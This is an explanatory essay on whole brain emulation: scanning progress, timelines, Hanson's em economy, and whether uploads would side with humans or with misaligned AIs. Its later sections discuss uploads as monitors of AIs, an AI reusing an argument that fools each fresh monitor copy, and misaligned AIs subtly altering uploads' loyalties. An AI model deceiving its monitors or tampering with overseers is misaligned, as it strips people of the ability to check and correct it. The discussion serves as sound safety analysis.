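# Whole brain emulations as a third party between biological humans and AIs

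## What uploads are, and what taking a side would mean

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into software by scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If this worked on a human brain, the result would be a software person, commonly called an upload, who remembers the scanned person's life and, at least at first, thinks much as that person did. No human upload exists, and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain.

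An upload would run on the same chips and power supply as artificial intelligence (AI), but it would remember having had a childhood. AI here means any system that engineers design or train without copying an individual brain. Misaligned AIs are those whose aims conflict with the aims of the people they should be serving. If biological humans (people living in ordinary human bodies) one day faced a serious conflict with misaligned AIs, uploads would be a third party with ties to both sides. There are no uploads to observe, so the evidence about which side they would take consists almost entirely of arguments, economic models, cost estimates and surveys.

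### The scan and the rules

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long technical survey of the field, sharply distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by any means. An emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it isn't there. By this standard, a chatbot trained on a dead relative's messages is an AI, however convincing it sounds. The report also reserves the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the original's neurons.

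Making an emulation involves two tasks, one of which is scanning the brain. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses, the contact points between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, people have fully checked 104.

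Present scanning methods destroy the tissue, so no living original would remain alongside the upload. The person would already have died, or the procedure would kill them.

The other task is to learn the rules by which brain cells work and change, since even a perfect wiring map does nothing on its own. Some of these rules operate within milliseconds, as when a neuron receives signals and either fires or doesn't. Others govern how connections strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and how they grow and disappear over days and weeks. The slower the process, the more molecular machinery it involves and the less anyone understands it. Slow changes are also very hard to watch, because the imaging methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue and so capture only a single moment. Most existing brain models leave out long-term learning.

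That omission matters a great deal for loyalty. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, and lost sleep impairs memory formation, without rewiring the brain from scratch. So an upload with a perfect map of the brain but slightly wrong rules for how it changes might wake up recognisably itself, then learn, feel and form attachments differently from the original, somewhat like a person who has taken an unfamiliar medication for years. Any argument that uploads would keep their human attachments depends on those rules being right.

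### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The tiny worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its first wiring map in 1986. Four decades later, nobody has fully emulated it. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, blames a lack of data rather than computing power. The best recordings capture about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and under a third when it can crawl. A deeper problem is that neurons also release chemicals that act outside their synapses, so signals often take routes that the wiring map does not predict. Researchers found this in an experiment, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, in which they switched on worm neurons with light and measured how activity spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Recent models have made real progress, reproducing some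 sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl, but they do not cover everything a worm does.

Work on fruit flies has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from a complete map of an adult fly's brain, with over 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Every model neuron follows the same equation, adding up its inputs and firing when the total crosses a threshold. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by one constant for the entire brain, the only number the team fitted to data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model still got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. That such a crude model did so well suggests that in flies, at least, wiring carries a lot of the information. But the model's neurons fire only when stimulated, and the model cannot learn.

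Public claims went beyond this in 2026. In March the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the demonstration's brain emulation came from the 2024 model, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, puts it at over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days hobbyists had it playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

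In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code behind the demos he could trace and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The developer of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on a single track, and it made little use of what it saw. In other demos, a flexible trained controller added on top of the connectome produced the interesting behavior. Mineault writes that getting a fly model to go from sensing to acting through its own intact wiring is still a research problem.

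A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, around 0.2% of the whole, and the detailed models cover only single regions. Light scatters in tissue, so no microscope can record all of a living mouse's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way around this. Researchers would therefore have to work out what neurons do from their structure and chemistry alone. A human upload depends on this too, and nobody yet knows whether it is possible.

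The nearest thing to a whole-brain model of a human is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China. According to Schons, it simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), covering about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution far too coarse to show individual cells. The run tested whether computers can handle a simulation of this size, and it did not produce an upload of that author in any useful sense.

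### When uploads might arrive

The survey's short companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade. Schons guesses that, if that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. His error bars allow up to ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could push the human date into the 2090s.

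Eon is far more optimistic and plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly emulation. That is hard to reconcile with the available data. The US National Institutes of Health launched a large brain-mapping programme in 2023, and according to Schons it aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. A company can move faster than a government programme, but Eon would need a wiring map that does not exist, and nobody can fully record a mouse brain's activity.

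Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many people to fill the gaps in each person's data. A generic brain would not have any particular person's memories or relationships, so it would not be an upload in the sense that matters here. Even the late 2040s date is therefore for something short of an upload.

Could AI speed all this up? In part. AI already does much of the tracing, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could presumably finish that job and design better experiments. The biology would still take time. A rough estimate from 2026 adds up the steps that have to happen one after another:

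- Three to twelve months to work out and check the rules by which neurons change, since each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature.
- Two to four months to scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare it with mouse behaviour, longer if something turns out to be wrong.
- Two to four months to prepare, image and reconstruct a human brain.

If everything works the first time, that is a little over half a year. A year or more seems more likely, because validating long-term behaviour is slow and a failed human scan destroys the brain. Schons is sceptical for similar reasons. He doubts that AI's gains in particular steps would multiply across a process with dozens of dependencies, much of which is handling wet tissue.

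These dates suggest that AIs will probably arrive before uploads. On Schons's timeline, uploads would come first only if an AI able to do most human intellectual work took more than twenty years to develop. Even if such an AI arrived tomorrow and was devoted to brain emulation, uploads would still be about a year behind it.

### Why it matters who comes first

If uploads came first anyway, copies of engineers and officials could work on AI design, own shares in AI companies and sit on the bodies that regulate AI. Uploads would then help decide which AIs were built, and with what aims, before there were any AIs to side with.

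Developing uploads before advanced AI has its own dangers. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts several of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People might go on to build AIs more intelligent than any upload, and the world would then face two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. Brain-scanning research could also help people build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying any person, and which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds of AI. An attempt to create uploads first might therefore produce this less safe kind of AI before any uploads exist.

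If AIs come first, uploads will begin in a world that AIs have already shaped. AIs may run the data centres and may have helped draft the laws. They would probably have done much of the work of creating uploads. Somebody, human or AI, would have decided whom to scan, and that choice could do much to determine where the uploads' sympathies lie. A thousand volunteers from one AI company would not have the same sympathies as a thousand people picked by lottery.

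Which side uploads would take matters most if they arrive when AIs are powerful but the contest between AIs and humans is still undecided. If AIs turned out to serve humans loyally, uploads might never face a conflict in which to take sides. If misaligned AIs had already won, uploads would exist only where those AIs had some use for them. Governments could prolong the undecided period by halting AI development while brain emulation caught up, but the halt would have to last until every step listed above was complete.

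### What an upload shares with each side

An upload is in the same physical situation as an AI. It needs a lot of chips, memory, power and cooling (Schons puts a human-scale model at about 20,000 GPUs), and it stops running if nobody pays for them. Whoever controls the hardware can copy, pause, edit or delete the upload, and can run it faster or slower than a person, though perhaps only a few times faster to begin with. Backups would reduce some of this risk, since losing one copy need not mean losing the person, but they are also stored on somebody's hardware.

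An emulation's ties to biological humans are mostly the memories, motives, relationships and language it keeps from the original person. Language is the weakest tie, since AIs trained on human writing have it too. Memory is the strongest, because an emulation by definition retains the traces left by the original's experiences, while a language model has only what people wrote down. Relationships also depend on the other person. A widow, for example, may or may not accept that an emulation is her husband.

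Whether uploads would have human motives is contested. 80,000 Hours thinks an emulated brain is more likely to have human-like motives than other kinds of advanced AI, but doubts that those motives would necessarily last in such an alien environment. It also points out that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Even an upload that inherited human motives perfectly could therefore side against humans, as people often do against each other.

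Most of an upload's ties to humans come from its life before the scan, while its ties to AIs come from the conditions it lives under afterwards. People have long asked how much a person's past matters compared with their present circumstances, but nobody has had to answer that for someone who might live for centuries on rented hardware.

### Three questions in one

Taking a side in a conflict means giving one party labour, information, votes, money or force, or withholding them from it, so it depends on what uploads would do, whatever they felt. The question "whose side would uploads be on?" combines three questions: what they would want, what they would need to keep existing, and what they could do.

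An upload of a retired nurse might have a daughter who is still alive in an ordinary body. She wants her daughter safe, so her wants put her on the humans' side, but she also needs the AIs that allocate hardware in her data centre to keep her running. Neither fact affects the conflict if she has no access to anything outside her virtual flat, but both matter a great deal if she has the administrator's passwords. If she has them and keeps quiet for fear of deletion, she has in effect helped the AIs, even though her affections haven't changed.

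The three questions also call for different evidence. What uploads would want depends on human psychology and on how faithful the emulation is. What they would need depends on economics, especially what hardware costs and who owns it. What they could do depends on their numbers, their legal rights and the systems they can reach. The answers are also likely to differ among uploads, as they do among humans.

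Four positions on the question deserve a serious hearing:

- The economist Robin Hanson, who calls uploads "ems", holds that uploads and biological humans living under the same law and property system would both have reason to keep it standing.
- On the argument from descent, uploads would side with humans because they begin as humans, with human memories and people they love.
- On the argument from shared digital existence, they would side with AIs because both live on hardware that others may control and both can be copied, altered or deleted.
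- The remaining view is that uploads would act for themselves, since copies of the same few people might trust one another more than they trusted anybody else.

These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Hanson's is mainly about what uploads would need, and the argument from descent is about what they would want, so both could be true of the same upload. All four positions assume that uploads arrive early enough and in large enough numbers to matter. If uploads arrive late and cost far more to run than AIs, their sympathies may have very little effect.

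## The case that shared law and property would hold uploads and humans together: Hanson's em economy

Robin Hanson's case for peace between uploads and humans rests on what uploads would lose by robbing people who own a great deal and can't defend it, and very little on affection. He sets the argument in the economy of *The Age of Em* (2016), where he assumes that brain emulation has become cheap and uses standard results from economics and other fields to work out what follows. His emulations, or "ems," are nearly black boxes that nobody knows how to redesign beyond a limited set of tweaks.

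### One lawyer, copied

In an early essay on the same idea, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions. The copy would start with little more than the lawyer's training, and perhaps a loan to pay off for the hardware she runs on. If the lawyer thinks such a life would still be worth living, she agrees, and she and her copies can then accept more offers of the same kind.

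Suppose lawyers earn $200,000 a year, and the chips, power and cooling for one em lawyer cost $20,000. An investor who pays for a copy can collect much of the difference, so investors keep paying for copies, and each new copy lowers the price of legal work. The copying stops when the wage reaches the least that any capable em will accept. Most people would refuse to live on so little, but the wage would still fall that far because investors would copy the few who are willing. Hanson expects a large fraction of contract lawyers to be copies of one woman.

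Hanson expects that once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and there are about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the invented example, that means at most $80,000. Rare skill would no longer earn much extra, because any employer could hire a copy of the most skilled em.

Biological lawyers face the same falling price for their work, and they couldn't live on it if, as Hanson expects, an em costs far less to run than a human body costs to feed and house. That is a big assumption, since on Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human-scale model, an em would cost much more than the lawyer she replaced. In the mathematical growth model of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first take only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages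 rise along with computer productivity. Wages can fall later, once computers do most jobs. Ems would probably shorten the period of rising wages, since an em can do nearly everything a person can.

### Doubling every month

Hanson argues that a shortage of workers holds the economy back. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines aren't worth much without extra workers, and people take decades to raise and train. A trained em is ready as soon as there is a computer to run it on, so workers and machines can multiply together. Hanson uses one month as his working figure for the economy's doubling time.

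He reaches that figure in two ways. First, today's factories take roughly one to three months to make machines similar in kind and total mass to the ones they contain. Second, growth has sped up before. He estimates that the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Another similar jump would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

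Bryan Caplan, another economist, reviewed the book on Econlib and called the growth forecast its "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce materials or any crucial job that ems did badly could hold back everything else, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. In a later exchange there, Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answered that doubling the economy every month would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

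I think Caplan is more convincing here, and this matters for the peace argument because the humans' comfortable retirement depends on fast growth.

If the em economy doubled every month, $10,000 in a fund that kept pace with it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, to about $41 million, before any spending. If ems only doubled today's growth rate, the same investor would be out of work and have about $20,000 after seven or eight years. Wages could collapse in either case, because copying ems and running them on cheap hardware would be enough to cause it.

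### Everyone retires at once

Humans would start out owning nearly everything because the em economy would grow out of theirs. They would hold land, shares, bonds and patents, and would be the ems' creditors. In the 1994 essay, most people end up better off only if they own a reasonable spread of assets and a large part of upload wages goes to repaying loans. Hanson suggests that lenders could discourage default by refusing credit to every copy of a person if one copy had deliberately failed to pay.

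In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that people who own little besides their ability to work would run out of money and starve unless they had arranged insurance or some kind of sharing beforehand. He guesses that some places would manage this and others wouldn't. Governments could also tax uploads to compensate the people who lose out, though he admits in a footnote to the essay that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

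Humans' share of wealth would shrink over time, even as their total wealth grew. Caplan thinks they would still be "ultimately in charge", as shareholders are in charge of a company's workers. Hanson, replying to a reader in the comments on Caplan's review, asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies today. Humans might therefore earn an income from their property without having much power.

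Nick Bostrom has described a poorer version of this future, in which most humans are "idle rentiers" scraping by on savings or state support. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of his book, replies that humans would do well if they had some capital and nobody stole it or cleverly manoeuvred it away from them. Hanson's argument for peace addresses the risk of theft.

### Why ems might leave the retirees alone

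Hanson says working people today don't kill pensioners and take their savings because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that workers also rely on, and because many workers have direct social ties to pensioners. He hopes that "ordinary humans become the retirees of this new world", and thinks ems may be reluctant to expropriate or exterminate humans for the same reasons.

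Hanson acknowledges that workers today expect to grow old, whereas no em expects to become human. But ems do expect to retire. As he explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, a typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it lives through a subjective century in roughly one calendar month. By then its mind is too inflexible to compete with younger workers, and it has to slow down and live on its savings.

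The psychiatrist Scott Alexander works through such a retirement in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. If running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, running it at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which an em with $10 in savings could cover indefinitely with a bond paying 1%. Like a biological human with a share portfolio, such an em would be slow, do no work and depend entirely on courts and banks honouring an old claim.

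The 1994 essay explains the mechanism with a joke about height. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next week's victims, and nobody knows where it would end. Similarly, an em tempted by human wealth has to consider the precedent that taking it would set. If courts let a majority take the property of one slow, idle, wealthy group, retired ems would have good reason to fear that they were next.

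Not every em would have a retirement to protect, because most would be short-lived copies that end after a few hours' work. Alexander describes thousands of copies pooling their savings so that one of them, chosen at random, can retire. Copy clans, the groups of all copies of one person, would probably have the strongest interest in secure property. Hanson expects them to handle finance and legal liability for their members. The argument also depends on ems being free to own property, since enslaved ems would have no savings to lose.

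### What Hanson claims for it

Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope". His book says only that ems may be reluctant to expropriate humans if they share the same or closely connected systems with humans and keep many direct ties to them. When Caplan objected that even a small risk of expropriation in each em generation would add up within a single human year, Hanson replied that he had never meant to offer that much reassurance.

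Hanson says very little about what comes after the em era. It might last a year or two of calendar time, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he said that something else might follow it, "I know not what". In his talk he told the audience to worry less about whether ems would leave humans in peace than about not knowing what happens next. Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting the book's analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition.

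### Ems against ems

Hanson doesn't expect ems to act as one party. They would differ in wealth, in clan size, in whether they remembered the human era and in whether they worked in physical or virtual surroundings. Speed would probably matter most. He expects ems to cluster at particular speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below, with faster ems having higher status. Their politics might consist largely of shifting coalitions among clans.

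Some of these divisions could turn violent. In his Reason magazine review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey lists possible conflicts between rival em cities, between fast and slow ems, and between rich and poor clans. He also doubts that short-lived copies would accept deletion as calmly as Hanson supposes. Hanson expects big em cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review in Scientific American, points out that a few large bombs could wipe out a population packed into a handful of megacities.

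A divided em society would find it harder to organise to rob all humans, and some factions might want human investors as allies. Alexander notes that slow em retirees, like American pensioners, might have outsized political influence. They would use it to protect people who live on savings. But a city fighting for survival might seize any wealth it could reach, and human owners would be easy to rob. Human investors could also lose everything in a war among ems.

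### When robbery would pay

A rough calculation shows when ems would gain by robbing humans. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and ems could seize it and divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. Each em's wealth would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that the robbery weakens property law, giving each em an extra chance *p* of losing everything. An em who cares only about expected wealth gains from the robbery if (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) is greater than 1, that is, if *p* is smaller than *h*.

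If humans own 90% of everything, ems gain by robbing them unless doing so makes later ruin more than 90% likely. If humans own 1%, an extra risk of just over 1% is enough to deter ems. So the humans' large early holdings, which Caplan finds comforting, also give ems the most reason to rob them, and humans become safer in this respect as their share shrinks. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to production, both of which favour peace. It also leaves out ems with no savings, who would have much less to fear from a breakdown in property law.

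The early ems would have the most to gain from robbing humans, but they would also tend to have the strongest personal reasons not to, because their spouses and children would still be living in ordinary bodies. These social ties would probably weaken as newer ems formed attachments to one another.

The risk *p* depends on whether ems could rob humans without alarming anyone else. The comparison with height fails here because tallness has no exact cutoff, while the line between biological humans and ems is about as clear as a legal category can be. Governments have sometimes robbed a well-defined group while keeping everyone else's property fairly secure. Henry VIII's government dissolved England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land. Other landowners kept their confidence in property and bought much of the land from the Crown. Ems could likewise pass a tax only on owners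 with biological bodies.

Hanson wants to make the division between humans and uploads matter less. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recommends that humans and powerful strangers live intermingled, and that the same institutions keep the peace within each group and between them. He had warned in 1994 that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and that it would be unwise to banish uploads or treat them as property.

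His own scenario makes this hard. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans. When a person takes ten seconds to answer a question, an em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of nearly three hours. Ems can slow down for a conversation, and retired ems might make decent company for humans, but the ems running firms and cities would have little everyday contact with humans. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, though not respect.

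Humans could also lose out even if every law stayed in force. In the same post he concedes that richer strangers can outbid everyone else for things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Land and energy are limited too, so a human whose fortune grew a thousandfold while em fortunes grew a millionfold could buy plenty of manufactured goods but might not be able to afford a field.

### When AIs own things too

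Hanson's main scenario has no rival AI. He assumes that when ems arrive, other AI research will be less than halfway to human ability. He asked veteran researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way, a rate that would put human-level AI two to four centuries off. Alexander complained at the time that this ignored published surveys of researchers, whose estimates were generally under 50 years. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), also calls the difficulty of understanding intelligence one of the book's most uncertain assumptions. That assumption looks weaker now that AIs seem likely to arrive well before uploads.

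Hanson wrote in 1994 that human-level AI at a competitive price would end the upload era. A struggle between humans and misaligned AIs would therefore begin roughly where his analysis stops, which limits what the book can contribute to a question about three parties.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to AIs in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree needs the locals to respect property but not to share their values. He thinks humans could rely on the robots' law in the same way, as long as the robots also use that law among themselves. In a related proposal, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues in episode *44* of the podcast AXRP (2025) that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue would reduce the risk of their attacking humanity.

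If many AIs with separate interests owned property on those terms, each would have some reason to leave other owners alone, and uploads might never have to take a side. If AIs were themselves property, they would have no savings or legal protections to lose by revolting. An upload with shares and a hardware lease would have a lot to lose, so in that case Hanson's argument implies that uploads would side with humans out of self-interest, whatever they felt about them.

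The argument fails if the AIs don't need the law to protect their own property. They might keep the peace among themselves by inspecting one another's code, or one AI might be powerful enough to have no equals to fear. In either case, robbing humans would not set a precedent that endangered the AIs' own property. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Hanson's 2009 post, saying that law of this kind needs effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power, and might work if AIs were numerous and competed with one another.

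AIs would also affect whether uploads needed human owners. In the em economy, human investors pay for the first scans and hardware. If AIs already owned the data centres and made the loans, an upload could lose all its human creditors and carry on as before, provided its AI landlord still honoured the lease. Uploads created that late might also own very little, because the dead original's estate would go to the heirs unless the law treated the upload as the same person.

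If AIs could also do the uploads' work more cheaply, uploads could not earn a living and would have to survive on savings or charity, as biological humans do in Hanson's scenario. They would have good reason to want retirees' property respected, but very little power to insist on it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson's 2009 post, argues that trading with a powerful AI would be far worse than having one that wanted people to get what they value. Likewise, humans would be better off with uploads who still cared about them than with uploads who only traded with them, because uploads who cared might protect them even without an economic reason.

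## The case that uploads would side with humans because they come from them

Unlike Hanson's argument, which gives uploads a reason only to leave humans alone, the argument from descent gives them a reason to protect humans, even at some sacrifice to themselves. It doesn't depend on assumptions about courts or savings. If something in a woman's brain makes her worry about her daughter, a faithful copy of that brain will worry too. The copy will also have her friendships and grudges, her idea of what is decent, and her sense of belonging to her town.

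An AI may have no concern for people. Training can teach a language model to write tenderly about daughters, but developers can only reward what the model does, and several different aims could produce the same paragraph. The developers of an upload wouldn't have to instill concern for people, because it would arrive with the brain.

Anna Salamon presented a version of this argument, worked out with Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) She called uploads "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs. She said they would have human values and would care whether other people were harmed, then added "maybe" and showed a picture of marching soldiers. Humans have a long record of behavior, and although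 much of it consists of armies harming people, Salamon thought that having this record would let people build more of the safety measures before uploads existed.

### A copy and its original

Many researchers doubt that an AI much more capable than a person could be kept aligned, meaning that it would keep pursuing what that person wants. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth offers an upload as proof that such an aligned agent can exist. A scanned copy of Wyeth's brain, run faster than the original, would be more capable than Wyeth, but Wyeth expects it would feel sentimental about its original and keep trying to protect the same family and friends.

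Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If it somehow gained control of everything, it would protect the original and wouldn't want anyone to take her apart for her atoms. Wyeth also considers a stronger claim, that a copy could serve its original's wishes almost perfectly, and thinks this is approximately true of some people and false of others.

The evidence is Wyeth's prediction of Wyeth's own behaviour, and people often mispredict what they will do under pressure. Wyeth also gives a case where the prediction would fail. If the original forced the copy to work constantly for no reward, the copy might scheme to escape and take over the original's life. The copy would see this as taking back its own life, since it remembers buying the house and marrying the husband. Coming from a human may therefore give an upload a claim against its original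 as well as a fondness for her.

Present scanning methods would kill the person scanned, so the upload would have no living original to care about. Its affection would have to be for the people that person loved.

### Four thousand years of safety work

Salamon wanted to use human loyalty to make AI safer. Suppose one country is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it develops uploads first and runs them at a thousand times human speed, its uploaded researchers will experience four thousand years before the rival catches up. They could spend that time designing safer AI, whereas an ordinary leader in an arms race has a strong incentive to skimp on safety.

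The speed-up may be far smaller. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts early uploads at no more than about five times human speed, a speed at which four years would feel like twenty. If uploads did run a thousand times faster than people, ordinary computers would seem a thousand times slower to them. A month-long AI training run would feel like 83 years, so they would have to do most of their work by thinking.

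Salamon counted it as an advantage that computers would seem slow to uploads. She cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so from their point of view the minimum would stop falling, and they would have time to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

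She also warned that uploading isn't a stable state. If biological researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can design it faster, so a world with uploads ends up with AGI unless somebody permanently stops the research. She still thought uploads would probably improve humanity's chances, but was least sure whether anyone could develop them before AGI. If AIs come first, as now seems likely, nobody gets the four thousand years unless AI development halts.

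Even perfectly loyal uploads could cause a catastrophe if they got alignment wrong. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about a similar plan, one reader thought that a community of ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work could solve alignment. Another guessed that they would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that didn't work and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

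### Researchers who can't remember

The plan in that dialogue came from a researcher who goes by davidad, who had proposed a way to get human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Uploading appealed because it would let alignment researchers be run faster, instead of trying to make them more productive. Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart joined him to discuss the plan. The host suggested in the introduction that an upload of human origin might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

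Memory is a problem for the argument that uploads would be loyal to humans. In the comments on the dialogue, davidad wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One reader imagined a mathematics olympiad medallist who becomes such an upload just before the exam. She might still solve the problems, but as another reader answered, she had done most of her figuring out during months of practice, and alignment research is mostly that kind of work.

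A research team of such uploads would have to split hard problems into pieces small enough for people who forget everything between one piece and the next. Davidad was very unsure whether that is possible. He also thought that even uploads who could retain memories wouldn't save the world, which is part of why he no longer pursues the idea.

Forgetful uploads look better suited to watching AIs. If an AI takes one second to act, an upload running at a thousand times human speed has nearly 17 minutes to consider the action and block it, compared with five seconds at five times human speed. Since she can't learn, she can't grow bored, make friends among the AIs or slowly change her mind. Her employers could start the same trusted person afresh for every shift.

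Salamon described how operators could test an upload repeatedly from the same saved state, then place the upload in a narrow role where they could predict her behaviour. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that the guards can watch every inmate. She called the vision "sort of" dystopian and admitted that moral objections might prevent it.

The arrangement also has a practical problem. If an AI found an argument that fooled the monitor, it could use it on every fresh copy, because none of them would remember having fallen for it. The arrangement also comes close to the mistreatment in Wyeth's caveat. A monitor who woke in a cell with her last memory years out of date could work out fairly quickly what her employers were doing to her, and she might come to resent it even in the short time she had.

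AIs can also monitor other AIs, and far more cheaply. Uploads would be worth using as monitors only if people had better reasons to trust them than to trust AIs.

### Almost the same person

Those reasons depend on how well the emulation copies motives, and an emulation that can hold a conversation could still be too inaccurate to trust. The 2026 memo notes that patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the fast signalling behind speech seems fairly robust. The rules by which a brain changes look much more delicate. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects cognitive style. An upload with slightly wrong rules might enter states that no biological brain can reach. According to the memo, uploading could easily produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

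Kindness may be harder to copy than intelligence. A neuroscience-minded commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says the cortex, which does most of the learning, runs one fairly uniform algorithm. The commenter says innate drives such as compassion come from a separate part of the brain made up of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own idiosyncratic function. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so finishing at that rate would take centuries.

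A scan would capture those groups, and a good enough emulation would run them without anybody understanding them. But researchers will probably get the rules of neuron behaviour right first in the parts of the brain where the same patterns repeat millions of times. An early upload might therefore remember her daughter's birthday and reason as well as ever, but feel very little when her daughter was in danger.

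The reply in the davidad dialogue is that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise signs that something has gone badly wrong. A participant worried about "humanish" systems that look and behave like people but work differently inside, and expected experiments to expose them. Researchers could check whether an upload's responses had the same causes as those in a living brain. Thiergart and davidad both preferred copying the brain's structure to training a neural network to imitate its activity, because an imitation might behave unpredictably in situations its training didn't cover.

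This is a good reply for faults that appear within hours. Faults in long-term learning would take months to appear, and by then the upload might have the administrator's passwords. If misaligned AIs helped create the upload, they could also slightly alter its loyalties in a way that human inspectors would struggle to tell from an accidental error.

### Humans against other humans

Even a perfect upload is a copy of a human, and humans don't reliably want what is good for one another. *3. Uploading*, the third essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues this point, citing Joseph Stalin and the existence of locks as evidence. Wanting what humans want is very different from wanting other humans to have it. The essay calls the second attitude love, but even a good parent's love is less selfless than alignment requires. A truly aligned agent would have no self-interested desires and would care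 about its own survival only as a means to keep helping.

That standard makes sense for somebody about to receive unlimited power, but siding with humans against misaligned AIs requires much less. People who lock their doors against their neighbours have often fought beside them against an invader, and the essay grants that most people have a working conscience and are less badly misaligned than an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The objection shows that nobody should hand the world to an upload, but not that uploads would want the AIs to win. Some uploads might still side with the AIs, as some people have always collaborated with invaders.

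One commenter proposed editing the upload, expecting that researchers with full access to read and change an emulated brain could make it far better aligned than an unfamiliar artificial network. The commenter called this dystopian but would do it anyway if humanity's survival were at stake. Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Every edit also weakens the original reason for trusting the upload, which was that nobody had designed its motives.

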